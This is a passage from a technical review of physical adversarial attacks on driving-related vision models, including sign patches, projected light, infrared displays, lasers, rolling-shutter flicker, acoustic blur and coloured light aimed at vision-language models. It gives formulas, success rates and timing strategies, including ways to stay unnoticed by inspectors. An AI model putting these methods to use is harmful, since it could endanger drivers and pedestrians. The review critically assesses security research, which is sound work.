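Jiang and colleagues offer two propositions about triggers that are separate from the patch, such as the cone. Proposition 1 is meant to show that context elsewhere in the image can influence a prediction. It uses the Shapley interaction index, a measure from cooperative game theory that treats pixels as players and the model's output as their payoff. For pixels p and q, the index compares q's contribution when p is present with its contribution when p is absent. According to the proposition, for any nonlinear end-to-end model (one whose output has a derivative with respect to every part of the input), the index is nonzero for at least one pair of pixels with one in the object and the other outside it.

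This claim is false as stated. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² is smooth and nonlinear, but the interaction between its inputs is zero because the second adds x₂² whether or not the first is present. The error in the proof is that the term meant to describe p's absence also sums over groups of pixels that contain p. Once that term is corrected, a zero index no longer leads to a contradiction.

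The error probably matters little for real detectors. Their layers mix information from neighbouring regions and apply nonlinear functions to the mixture, so some interaction is almost certain, and anyone with a copy of the model can test for it by adding a cone to the picture and reading the score. How far the cone's influence reaches depends on the network. If the network computes an output from a small window of the image, a cone outside that window cannot affect it. Switching also doesn't strictly require interaction. In the toy example, the cone and the patch each subtracted a fixed amount, and the switching came from the threshold.

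Proposition 2 gives an explicit recipe for a pattern. Let L be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so that a higher L means a worse answer. Let g₀ be the gradient of L without the cone and g₁ the gradient with it. The pattern is a single step of size α:

δ = α(g₁ − g₀)

The proposition requires the model to start out correct in both scenes, with a probability above the threshold β. It also requires the gradient g₁ to be large enough that ‖g₁‖² ≥ −log β / α, and the angle between the two gradients to be at least 90° (g₁ · g₀ ≤ 0).

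To first order, the step changes the loss in the scene without the cone by α(g₁ · g₀ − ‖g₀‖²), which cannot be positive, so the model stays correct. With the cone, the loss rises by α(‖g₁‖² − g₁ · g₀), which is at least −log β, enough to push the correct label below the threshold. For example, suppose β = 0.5, g₀ = (1, 0), g₁ = (0, 2) and α = 0.2, and the correct label starts at a probability of 74% in both scenes. The step raises that probability to about 90% without the cone and lowers it to about 33% with it.

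The algebra holds only to first order, because Jiang and colleagues treat the remainder of the Taylor expansion as negligible and drop it. That is safe for very small steps, but the size condition requires a step large enough to carry the model across its threshold. This conflict is worse for confident models, because the gradient of L is usually small where the probability of the correct label is close to 1, and α has to be large to compensate.

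The angle condition assumes away much of the difficulty. The attacker wants to raise the loss when the cone is present and lower it when the cone is absent, and g₁ · g₀ ≤ 0 means that these aims don't conflict. If the cone is the only difference between the scenes, the gradients on the sign's own pixels are probably fairly similar. The condition is also stricter than necessary. As long as the gradients are not parallel, a step along the component of g₁ perpendicular to g₀ will, to first order, raise the loss with the cone and leave the loss without it unchanged. The smaller that component is, the larger the pattern has to be.

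Where Proposition 2 applies, it guarantees that the correct label falls below the threshold, which would hide the sign, but not that the model outputs a label the attacker chose, as a targeted attack requires.

The closest experimental test suggests that one step is rarely enough. Tan and colleagues tried to produce three chosen labels at three image sizes on four classifiers. A single-step method succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while a method that takes many small steps succeeded 82% to 99% of the time. This doesn't directly refute Proposition 2, because their single-step method differs from the one in the proposition and was tested on the harder task of producing chosen labels. Jiang and colleagues also use many steps to make their patches.

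For coloured light, which falls on the patch itself, they use the extreme value theorem to argue that a continuous loss over a closed and bounded set of patterns has a minimum, so a best pattern exists. This does not show that the best pattern is effective. For example, if ε = 0, the only permitted pattern is no change at all, so a minimum exists but the attack does nothing.

These proofs also don't cover printing. Proposition 2 gives a δ for one image, but a printed patch, like the stop-sign stickers, has to work in many views. Each view adds another set for every state to the intersection above, and only experiments can show whether a usable pattern remains.

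### What a dormant state is worth

The usual argument for switching is that a pattern which is rarely active is rarely noticed. An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a sign, and each has a 0.5% chance of flagging an active pattern. The chance that at least one car flags a fixed pattern is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%.

If the pattern is active for a single car, the chance is 0.5%.

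This result depends largely on the cars being independent. Suppose instead that all the cars run the same software, which always flags one pattern in 200 and never flags the rest. Each car still has a 0.5% chance of flagging a randomly chosen pattern, but the chance that at least one car flags a fixed pattern is now also 0.5%, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Real traffic, with several makers and many copies of each maker's software, is presumably somewhere in between.

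The comparison also assumes that the fixed pattern has to stay up for all 1,000 cars. An attacker who knows when the target is coming could put up a sticker that only ten cars pass, giving an exposure of about 5%. A trigger that acts on the scene may also affect the car behind the target, so "active for a single car" is the best case.

The most fragile assumption is that nobody flags the dormant object. In the table, the one car that meets the active pattern keeps its 0.5% chance, and each of the other 999 cars has a small chance of flagging the dormant object.

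| Chance that a car flags the dormant object | Chance that at least one of the 1,000 cars flags something |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 99% |

A dormant object that is only a fifth as suspicious as the active pattern therefore loses most of the advantage. False activations have the same effect. If ordinary vibration activated the pattern for 2% of passing cars, each car's chance of flagging it would be 2% of 0.5%, or 0.01%, as in the second row. A projected pattern leaves no dormant object on the sign, so the first row describes it better, although someone may notice the projector.

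A suspicious dormant object also changes when the attacker should act. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a similar choice for states that stockpile secret software flaws, where using a flaw today may prevent its use later. SiliconANGLE (2014) gives their equation:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

V is the value of holding the resource, s is what is at stake today, and T is the lowest stake at which the holder uses the resource. G(T) is the average gain from a use, and w discounts the future. Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource survives use, and persistence, P, is the probability that it survives if unused.

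Using the resource now is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV, so the holder should act when s ≥ w(P − S)V. For a triggered patch, P is the chance that the dormant patch is still there at the next opportunity. If inspectors are about as likely to remove a dormant patch as a recently active one, P and S are nearly equal, the threshold drops to almost zero, and the attacker has little reason to wait for a better moment. Regular inspection of signs would therefore limit how selective an attacker can be about when to strike, even if it doesn't catch every patch.

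### Choosing the moment

If every activation carries some risk, the attacker has a budget. At 0.5% each, ten activations carry a total risk of about 5%.

*Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies how an attacker who may attack only k of n inputs should choose them when they arrive one at a time and cannot be revisited. It treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The inputs are the candidates, and the value of an input is the loss the attack would cause.

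Under their rule, VIRTUAL+, the attacker lets the first t inputs pass and keeps a list of the k highest values seen. The attacker then attacks each new input whose value exceeds the lowest on the list, replaces that lowest value with the new one, and stops after k attacks. With k = 1 and 1,000 cars, the attacker watches about 368 cars and then attacks the first that looks more vulnerable than all of them.

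The main result is that, for one attack and a long sequence, the rule is guaranteed at least 1/e (about 37%) of the expected value achieved by an attacker who knows the whole sequence in advance. The guarantee is at least 42.7% for two attacks, 45.7% for three and 47.7% for four. An attacker without access to the target model has to estimate values on a substitute. If each input that is truly among the best k also ranks among the best k on the substitute with probability at least γ, the guarantee is at worst multiplied by γ.

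To test VIRTUAL+, Mladenovic and colleagues shuffled standard sets of test images into streams and measured what share of the chosen images the target misclassified. On small colour photographs, with 100 attacks and a single-step method, VIRTUAL+ succeeded 86.3% of the time and random choice 59.2%. But on handwritten digits with a stronger, multi-step method, VIRTUAL+ succeeded only 49.3% of the time and random choice 67.2%. Many attacks that looked strong on the substitute failed on the target, so ranking by estimated loss led to poor choices.

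The theory also depends on random order, but traffic has rush hours, and successive frames from one camera are nearly identical. It also suits an attacker who will accept any victim. An attacker waiting for a particular taxi doesn't need to rank the cars and only has to choose when to act as the taxi approaches.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, deal with that second choice. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. The attacker wants to reduce the agent's total reward while altering at most Γ of the images it receives. Finding the best set of moments exactly is impractical, because an episode of L steps offers 2^L possibilities, so Lin and colleagues use a simple rule. They compute

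D(s) = maxₐ π(s, a) − minₐ π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and attack when D(s) reaches a set threshold. A large gap means that the agent strongly prefers one action, usually because the choice matters. In the video game Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle and large when the ball is about to get past it.

In five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the time steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The attacker could read the agent's preferences and edit its input directly, but someone at the roadside can do neither.

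Later work keeps the budget but changes the rule for deciding when to attack. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) applies the same series of yes-or-no decisions to attacks on driving software. *Learning to Attack* (2026) scores each opportunity on its chance of success, its impact and its stealth, and attacks if the score exceeds a threshold that changes with the remaining budget. It gives stealth more weight as the budget runs down.

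Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. In a driving simulator, it could delay either the camera image or the speed and route data up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps. Against one driving policy, delays at random moments led to collisions in 4.0% of episodes, compared with 6.8% without any attack. When the attacker learned when to attack and which input to delay, the rate rose to 35.6%. It still used about 24 delays per episode, so it attacked often. Against another policy, it caused collisions in 18.6% of episodes, compared with 32.2% for a rival that altered the content of the inputs, so good timing did not make up for a less suitable kind of interference.

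Waiting does not always help an attacker. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned attacker jammed the control of three simulated systems. On two of them, a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, it struck at the first opportunity and needed no less jamming than an attacker who started at once. It gained from waiting briefly and splitting its attack only on the third, a quadrotor. Timing an attack is worthwhile when some moments are much more critical than others and the attacker can recognise them. For example, a car approaching a stop sign must begin braking at a certain moment, which an attacker can estimate by watching the car.

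## Experiments with projected light, displays and lamps

An attack made of light disappears when the attacker turns it off, but other light in the scene can weaken it. Most experiments with projectors, screens and lamps have succeeded almost completely in the lighting the researchers chose, and some of the same attacks failed in brighter surroundings.

### Projecting a pattern onto a stop sign

Lovisotto and colleagues' projector attack, SLAP ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), has three steps. The first is to measure which colours the projector can produce on the sign. A projector can only add light to the sign's red surface, so most projected colours come out as shades of red, whereas a sticker can be black or white. The team projected 27 plain colours onto a real stop sign and filmed each one, which took less than two minutes.

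In the second step, they trained a small neural network on those measurements. Given the colour of a spot on the sign and the colour projected onto it, the network predicts the colour a camera will record. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a slight change to the projected image would change the recorded colours and, in turn, the detector's score.

The third step is to search for the best image to project, by minimising

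E[J(f(b + T(P(x, w))))] + λ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w).

Here w is the projected image, x is the clean sign, and P(x, w) is the network's prediction of how the sign will look with w projected onto it. T is a random change of distance, angle, rotation and brightness, and b is a road scene behind the sign. J is the score that the detector f gives to "stop sign" in the combined picture. E is the average of this score over many random scenes, much as Eykholt and colleagues did for their stickers. The second term, weighted by λ, discourages large changes to the sign. The third penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring parts of the image, because a camera would blur them.

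The team tested the projections on two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, and two small classifiers for traffic signs, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN. They filmed the sign in a lecture theatre from 1 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. The table gives the share of frames in which each model failed to recognise a stop sign. Each projection was made for the model and light level being tested.

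| Ambient light on the sign | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

In dim light, three of the four models missed the sign in over 99% of frames. (A second table in the paper gives figures up to 12 percentage points higher for the two classifiers in brighter light.) Mask-RCNN was the most resistant, and sometimes recognised a stop sign from its eight-sided outline alone. However, it took up to 14 times as long as YOLOv3 to process an image, a drawback in a moving car.

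Lovisotto and colleagues also tested their projections on Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose models they could not access. At 120 lux, the service missed the sign in every frame tested with the projections made for the two detectors, and in 72% and 77% of frames with those made for the classifiers. The test was small because the team sent only one frame in 30 and left out frames from more than 6 metres away, where the service missed most signs even without an attack. At 600 lux, the service still missed the sign in 16% to 24% of frames. Some of these misses were probably ordinary errors, since the projection made for Mask-RCNN fooled Mask-RCNN itself only 0.4% of the time in that light.

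The projections transferred better to some models than to others. At 120 lux, an image made for Mask-RCNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, but images made for either detector never fooled Gtsrb-CNN. An attacker who does not know the target model therefore has to guess at least its type.

The team also tested the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, when the ambient light was again about 120 lux. They projected the images they had made indoors onto the sign and drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. The classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the detectors missed it in over 77% of frames. An attacker could therefore prepare images for several light levels and swap between them on the day of the attack.

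### The light budget

A lux is one lumen per square metre, so the earlier figure of 2,000 lux for an office projector assumes that all of its 2,000 lumens land on one square metre. In the experiment, the projector emitted about 2,200 lumens, but only 800 lux reached the sign from 2 metres away. The beam therefore covered about 2.75 square metres. A 60-centimetre stop sign has an area of only 0.3 square metres, so roughly eight-ninths of the light missed it.

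When the ambient light was 120 lux, the projector's light on the sign was nearly seven times as bright. At 600 lux, it was only 1.3 times as bright, and the attack mostly failed. To keep that nearly sevenfold ratio on a sunny day, at around 18,000 lux, the projector would have to put about 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times what it delivered in the test. Better optics would help, but even if all of the projector's 2,200 lumens landed on the sign, they would provide only about 7,400 lux, less than half the level of the sunlight.

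Attacking from farther away also requires a more powerful projector. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 projector could deliver the same 800 lux from 7.5 metres away, and one costing over $44,000 could do so from 13 metres. They suggest dark overcast days and the hours around sunrise and sunset as realistic times for an attack. But the ambient light at sunrise or sunset on a clear day is about 400 lux, and Mask-RCNN already detected most of the attacked signs at 300 lux.

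### Screens on a car

A screen produces its own image, so the colour of the surface behind it doesn't matter. In the early reconfigurable attack described above, from 2020, Hoory and colleagues used flat screens on a parked car to show patches prepared for different viewing angles. One patch on a single screen at the back hid the car from YOLOv2 in at most 43% of frames. Adding a second screen on the side raised this to 74%. The second screen probably helped so much because a camera moving around a car soon loses sight of any one surface.

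Switching patches contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The attack worked best from the side of the car, where it hid the car in 90% of frames with the screens showing the same patches throughout. Switching between two sets from that side reduced success to 12%. Across a 45-degree arc behind the car, two sets did better than one (81% against 74%), but three and four sets did worse than one. For the full 90-degree test, the team combined the best arrangement for each part of the arc and hid the car in 80% of frames.

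These tests took place in an underground car park. The attack succeeded in at most 23% of frames outdoors at noon on a sunny day, because sunlight brightened the scene and reflected off the screens. The attack also transferred poorly to other models. Over the full arc, it hid the car from YOLOv3, a close relative of YOLOv2, in no more than 14% of frames, and it did not transfer to two detectors with a different design.

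A screen is also conspicuous. The ones in this experiment were 28 and 32 inches across. When switched off, such a screen might not fool the detector, but anyone walking past would still notice a black rectangle on the back of the car.

### A spinning infrared display

Kühr and colleagues tried to solve that problem with a spinning infrared display. A motor turns thin blades carrying infrared lamps in front of the sign. The blades move too fast for people to follow, so the display looks transparent, and people cannot see the infrared light. The team's camera, which had no infrared filter, recorded a bright magenta shape.

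At any instant the lamps occupy only a thin line, which takes one rotation to sweep out the full shape. This is why, as mentioned earlier, the exposure has to last at least that long:

t_exp ≥ 1/f_rot,

where t_exp is the exposure time and f_rot is the number of rotations per second. Cameras shorten their exposure in bright light, so in full daylight the motor would have to spin impractically fast.

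The team filmed 30-second clips of two signs, a stop sign and a German 30 km/h speed limit sign, and counted the share of frames that each model misread. These are some of the indoor results for a 30-centimetre display showing a full circle:

| Sign and model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
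| Stop sign, YOLO11 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speed limit, ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| Speed limit, ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The attack usually weakened as the camera got closer, presumably because more of the sign's own detail became visible around the glow. A car may therefore eventually read the sign correctly, but too late. At 30 km/h, a car needs about 5 metres to stop even if it brakes hard immediately.

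With the lamps off and the blades still turning, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small correctly classified every image from the main tests of the 30-centimetre display. Smaller displays and some other models produced a few errors. These results show how the device behaves when dormant, and they rule out the possibility that the attack worked only because the blades blocked the view. The team also moved the lit display to a part of the stop sign where their simulation predicted little effect. There, it fooled the two models in at most about 5% of frames at 5 and 10 metres, but at 20 metres a full circle still fooled ResNet-50 every time.

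The team describe the display as reconfigurable, and the attacker can load new content. But the infrared tests used only two shapes, a full circle and a pair of sectors, and neither was designed to produce a chosen label. The most common misclassification was "No Vehicles", which in Germany is an empty white disc with a red border. The experiments show that the switchable attack is effective, but not how much an attacker would gain by changing the picture.

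For the driving test, the team attached a 15-centimetre version to the speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it five times, from 30 metres away and at no more than 10 km/h. Across seven models, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. Results also varied between runs. ResNet-50, for example, misread 28% of frames in one run and 64% in another. Part of that variation may come from small samples, as six of the seven percentages for the fifth run match fractions of 39, which suggests that it had only 39 usable frames.

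At close range, night tests with car headlights pointed at the signs mostly gave higher success rates than the indoor tests. ConvNeXt small was an exception at 15 and 20 metres, where it misread the stop sign in fewer than 8% of frames when the display showed two sectors. Kühr and colleagues attribute this to an exposure too short to capture the sectors properly. The timing requirement can therefore make the attack fail in the dark as well.

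### Infrared laser reflections

A laser can concentrate its light on a small area from much further away than a projector or an ordinary lamp. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, aimed an infrared laser at part of a traffic sign, where it formed a round spot that people could not see. In cameras without an infrared filter, the spot looks purple, magenta or orange. The sign doesn't move, so the attacker does not have to track the car.

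The laser spot appears in the camera image as a grainy pattern called speckle. Light waves from a laser are in step with each other, and when they scatter off a slightly rough metal sign, they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Speckle is hard to simulate, so the team photographed real spots at various sizes and strengths and used software made for slow-motion video to generate the ones in between. A search program then added these spots to pictures of the sign and looked for the position, size and strength that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct answer.

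Indoors, the optimised spot fooled all the models in the main test 100% of the time. The optimisation made a large difference on the stop sign, where randomly placed spots succeeded 0% of the time on three models and 20% on a fourth. On the speed limit sign, random spots succeeded between 10% and 100% of the time, so the attacker did not need to optimise the spot against at least one model.

The 100% success rate on stop signs also depended on the camera's distance and the model attacked. A spot optimised for a camera 6 metres away hid the stop sign from YOLOv3 every time at that distance, but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Spots made for small classifiers did not fool the larger ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on stop signs, but always fooled them on speed limit signs. Sato and colleagues attribute this difference to contrast, since the spot stands out more on white than on red.

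Outdoors, they drove a car towards the signs from 12 metres away at up to 13 km/h. With a camera sold for use in cars, the classifiers misread between 80% and 100% of frames, by day and by night. However, the daylight measured only 982 lux, about one-eighteenth of the sunny-day figure that Lovisotto and colleagues use, and the team had already moved the laser closer to the sign to stay within safety limits. They did not test the attack in strong sunshine, where they expect it would require a laser in the most hazardous class.

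The attack was untargeted, and the attacker often could not have predicted the wrong label. In the drives, the share of frames given the same wrong label as in the simulation ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the sign, the model and the light.

### Flicker that the camera turns into stripes

A lamp can also exploit the way a camera reads out its image. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, which lights a traffic sign with a flickering coloured lamp. The flicker is too fast for people to notice, so the light looks ordinary, but a camera with a rolling shutter records coloured stripes across the sign.

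For each colour, the brightness recorded at column u and row v is

I(u, v) = I_amb(u, v) + I_att(u, v) · g(v),

where I_amb is the image under ambient light alone, I_att is what the lamp would add at full strength, and g(v) is the average of the lamp's signal while the camera exposes row v. Because g depends only on the row, the attacker can make horizontal stripes and nothing else. The formula also implies that a long exposure weakens the attack, because every row then averages over many flickers and ends up with nearly the same colour. GhostStripe therefore favours short exposures, while the spinning infrared display needs long ones, so a defender cannot stop both by fixing the exposure at one extreme.

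Making stripes in a single picture is fairly easy, but it is harder to keep them the same from frame to frame, and a driving system may treat a reading that keeps changing as a fault. If the lamp's pattern repeats 1% faster than the camera takes pictures, the stripes drift a little in every frame and cycle through the whole image in about 100 frames. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. At 10 metres it covers 3.2 times as many rows as at 32 metres, so the lamp has to stretch its pattern to match.

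Guo and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one matches the camera's frame rate and uses a roadside laser rangefinder to follow the car and adjust the pattern. It does not detect when each frame begins, so the stripes stay still but at an unknown height, and the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer results. The second version adds a sensor on the power cable of the victim's camera, which detects the start of each frame and signals the lamp by radio. This lets the attacker choose the wrong answer, but someone must first fit the sensor to the car, which they suggest a dishonest garage could do.

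Both versions are feedback-driven attacks, because a device observes the target and changes the pattern without human help. Hoory and colleagues had left out this automation. The attacker still doesn't see the victim's images, and instead uses the car's distance and, in the second version, the camera's timing.

The team tested GhostStripe on a real road between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. in partly cloudy weather, driving at about 10 km/h. The target was a stop sign, and the camera came from the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. Figures in the table are averages over the drives unless marked otherwise. Those for the two complete versions are for an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier.

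| Attack | Frames misread | Frames given the main or chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | About 0% | About 0% |
| Optimised stripes without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| First version (untargeted) | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Second version without vehicle tracking | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Second version (targeted) | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The last two rows give the clearest measurement so far of what feedback adds. Without tracking, the stripes suited the sign at only one distance, and the car classified the sign as "priority road", the attackers' chosen label, in about a third of frames. Tracking raised this to five-sixths. Attackers who could only query the classifier did nearly as well, at 82.4%. The higher figures in the paper's introduction, 94% and 97%, come from the best single runs.

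### Coloured light and vision-language models

All the models above choose from a fixed list of objects or signs. Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, can also describe a scene or answer questions about it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a triangle of coloured light can mislead these models.

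Nine numbers define the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for its corners. A genetic algorithm searches for a triangle that makes the correct label unlikely and spreads the model's confidence over many wrong ones. It starts with random triangles, keeps the ones that work best, and combines and slightly alters them over many rounds. At the largest permitted size, the triangle covers about 5% of a square image.

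In the digital tests, Zhao and colleagues added triangles to 300 photographs. Four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, correctly named the main object in 93% to 98% of the clean photographs but only 11% to 36% of the altered ones. Accuracy also fell in models that answer questions, from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2, as scored by GPT-4. The researchers call this transfer, but they had optimised the triangles on the kind of image encoder that these models use, so the targets were not entirely unknown.

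The physical tests used a torch shone through coloured film onto everyday objects, which were filmed for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. Some models classified a backpack as a vase, or a computer mouse as a remote control. The digital results predicted poorly which models would be vulnerable. OpenAI's version of CLIP had the lowest accuracy on the altered photographs, at 11%, and EVA-CLIP had the highest, but OpenAI's version resisted the real light better.

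The team optimised each triangle for one scene and a stationary camera, which is much easier than attacking a moving vehicle. A comparison with randomly placed triangles, like the one Sato and colleagues made with laser spots, would help show how much the search contributes. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment is weak evidence about the much more capable vision-language models of late 2026.

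### What the percentages count

Almost all the success rates above are percentages of video frames, and frames from one clip are not independent trials. In the SLAP road test, the phone recorded 240 frames a second while the car drove from 18 metres to 7 metres from the sign. At 10 to 15 km/h this takes about 3 to 4 seconds, so a single approach produces 600 to 1,000 nearly identical frames. A percentage based on so many frames looks precise, but it is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on another drive, with a different camera angle or a cloud in front of the sun.

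The same success rate can also describe very different risks. An attack that fools a car in 80% of frames on every drive still lets it recognise the sign in one frame out of five, which may be enough for it to stop. If the attack instead works perfectly on four drives out of five and fails completely on the fifth, the car never recognises the sign on those four drives. The untargeted version of GhostStripe seems closer to the second pattern. Its success rate averaged 81.5%, but the median was 96.8%, so a few bad runs pulled down a rate that was usually close to 100%.

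Most of the experiments used a stop sign, a speed limit sign or both, and the choice of sign strongly affects the results. At 5 metres, the infrared display fooled ResNet-50 in every frame with a stop sign and in 3% of frames with a speed limit sign. GhostStripe's untargeted version made the classifier misread a yield sign in 54.8% of frames when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and in none when the attacker could only query it. Testing one sign can prove that an attack is possible, but it can't show how many signs on a real route are vulnerable.

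The researchers also chose when to test, and reasonably picked conditions in which the attack could work. An attacker can also wait for dusk, unless the target is a particular vehicle, such as one taxi. The attacker then has to accept the light at the time the taxi passes, and needs the sign to look normal to the cars before and after it. The drives tested one car at a time with the attack running, so they don't show how reliably an attacker could turn it on for the taxi and off again before the next vehicle arrived.

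## Experiments that interfere with the camera itself

Researchers have used sound, light aimed into the lens, and electromagnetic interference to corrupt images while the camera was capturing or transmitting them. Unlike attacks that use a projector or lamp, these leave the scene unchanged. They hid objects easily but seldom made a model produce an output the attacker had chosen. In most of the tests, the attacker's device was less than a metre from the camera.

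### Sound that blurs the picture

The motion sensors used for image stabilisation each contain a small mass that shifts when the camera moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency also makes it shift, and the resulting false reading causes the blur described earlier.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, worked out how the blur depends on the false reading. In the two simplest cases it is

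L = f·a·T² / 2u for sideways movement, and

β = ω·T for rotation.

L is the length of the blur and β is its angle. The sensor's false readings are a (acceleration) and ω (speed of rotation), T is the exposure time, f is the lens's focal length and u is the distance to the object. The first formula is the distance covered under constant acceleration, ½aT², scaled down by the lens. Both kinds of blur grow with exposure time, so the same sound should cause more blur in dim light, when exposures are longer. False sideways movement blurs distant objects less than near ones, while false rotation blurs both equally.

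The attacker can therefore choose how the picture smears, but can't edit only one part of it. Ji and colleagues used an automated search that tries different blurs on a photograph of the scene until one produces the wanted result. The search requires only the detector's labels and confidence scores.

The experiments used simulated blur on 400 road photographs with five detectors, then real sound on a phone in a moving car. The simulated figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded, which varies with the detector and the set of photographs. The figures for real sound are the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded.

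| Goal | Simulated blur | Real sound, average | Real sound, lowest and highest scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98.3% | 95.2%, 100% |
| Create any object | 69.5% to 97.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Create a chosen kind of object | 16.6% to 46.2% | 43.7% | 17.1%, 75.7% |
| Change an object's label to any other | 67.0% to 99.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Change it to a chosen label | 16.6% to 34.1% | 43.1% | 15.0%, 81.4% |

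Enough blur hides almost any object, but creating a chosen object is much harder, and how hard depends on the object. In the simulations, the search created a car in 57.5% to 90.5% of attempts, but a stop sign in at most 16.5%.

The test with real sound favoured the attacker. The sound source was inside the car, about 10 centimetres from the phone. For each attack, the team first photographed the scene, computed the best blur on a server, and waited for the sound to stabilise before recording. An attacker at the roadside would have to predict what the camera was about to capture. Each average covers 600 frames, but they come from only four attacks, each recorded in a five-second clip of a different scene.

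In a separate test, Ji and colleagues produced a false sensor reading from 1.1 metres away, but they measured only the sensor's output, not the effect on a detector. Speech and white noise at the same volume did not cause false readings, so everyday sounds are unlikely to cause them. The team did not test cameras built into self-driving vehicles, and they acknowledge it is unclear which products are at risk.

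Some later work only simulates the sound. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks software that follows objects from frame to frame. It models acoustic blur as a smooth function so that a computer can optimise it directly. This can identify the most harmful blurs, but an attacker would still have to produce them with real sound.

Sound can also shake the camera. In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), low-pitched sound reduced the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 by nearly 10%. The drop occurred in two ranges of pitch, where the camera's housing probably resonates. The effect is modest, and the attacker cannot choose which objects the detector misses.

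*Banshee* (2026) demonstrates finer control on a commercial drone whose camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. The attacker measures how the gimbal responds to sound, then adjusts the sound during the attack to keep pushing the camera in one direction. The drone's tracking software then loses its target or starts following a different one. Moving the target within the image is enough to confuse the tracker, so the attacker doesn't need to find a blur that resembles a particular object.

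### Light aimed into the lens

A pulsing laser pointed at a camera with a rolling shutter brightens only the rows that are exposed during each pulse. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, modelled the height of the resulting stripe. Leaving out small rounding terms, the number of brightened rows is

N ≈ (t_exp + t_on) / Δt,

where t_exp is the exposure time of each row, t_on is the length of the pulse and Δt is the delay between one row and the next.

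The exposure time limits how thin a stripe can be. If each row starts its exposure 20 microseconds after the previous one, even an instantaneous flash brightens about 10 rows when the exposure is 200 microseconds. At night, with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the same flash brightens about 500 rows, roughly half of a high-definition picture. Bright daylight allows thinner stripes but also requires a stronger laser, because the camera collects less of the laser's light during the shorter exposure.

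Köhler and colleagues produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tested, including a webcam, a phone and several security cameras. The attack did not work on an eighth camera, which exposed all its rows at once.

To measure the effect on object detectors, the team recorded stripes with one camera in near darkness and added them digitally to frames from 75 driving and surveillance videos, making about 7 million altered images. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the altered image overlapped enough with its original box. For the same total amount of light, many thin stripes hid more objects than a few thick ones. At the most effective settings, the stripes hid up to 90% of objects from the fast detector SSD and up to 65% from the slower Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a lower maximum, 75%. Because the stripes were added after filming, the test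 leaves out any reaction by the camera's automatic exposure or focus.

Blinding the camera with bright light would be easier than adding stripes to its images, but also easier to detect. A check that compared successive frames, set to raise no false alarms, caught every simulated blinding attack but only 6.55% of the striped images.

The attacker in Köhler and colleagues' work cannot see the camera's video, so the stripes land at random heights and can't be aimed at a particular object. Matching the camera's frame rate is fairly easy. If the camera runs at 30.0025 frames per second instead of the advertised 30, stripes timed for 30 take 400 seconds to drift through the whole picture. But the attacker also needs to know when each frame begins, which can't be worked out from the frame rate. Guo and colleagues had the same problem with their flickering lamp and solved it by putting a sensor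 on the victim's car.

*Rolling Colors*, another laser attack, needs more precise placement because its coloured stripe has to cover a traffic light in the image. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews attacks of this kind and reports that changing green to red, which makes a car stop when it should go, worked better than changing red to green, which could send it through a red light. Liu and colleagues reduced the need for precision by using laser stripes only to trigger a printed patch.

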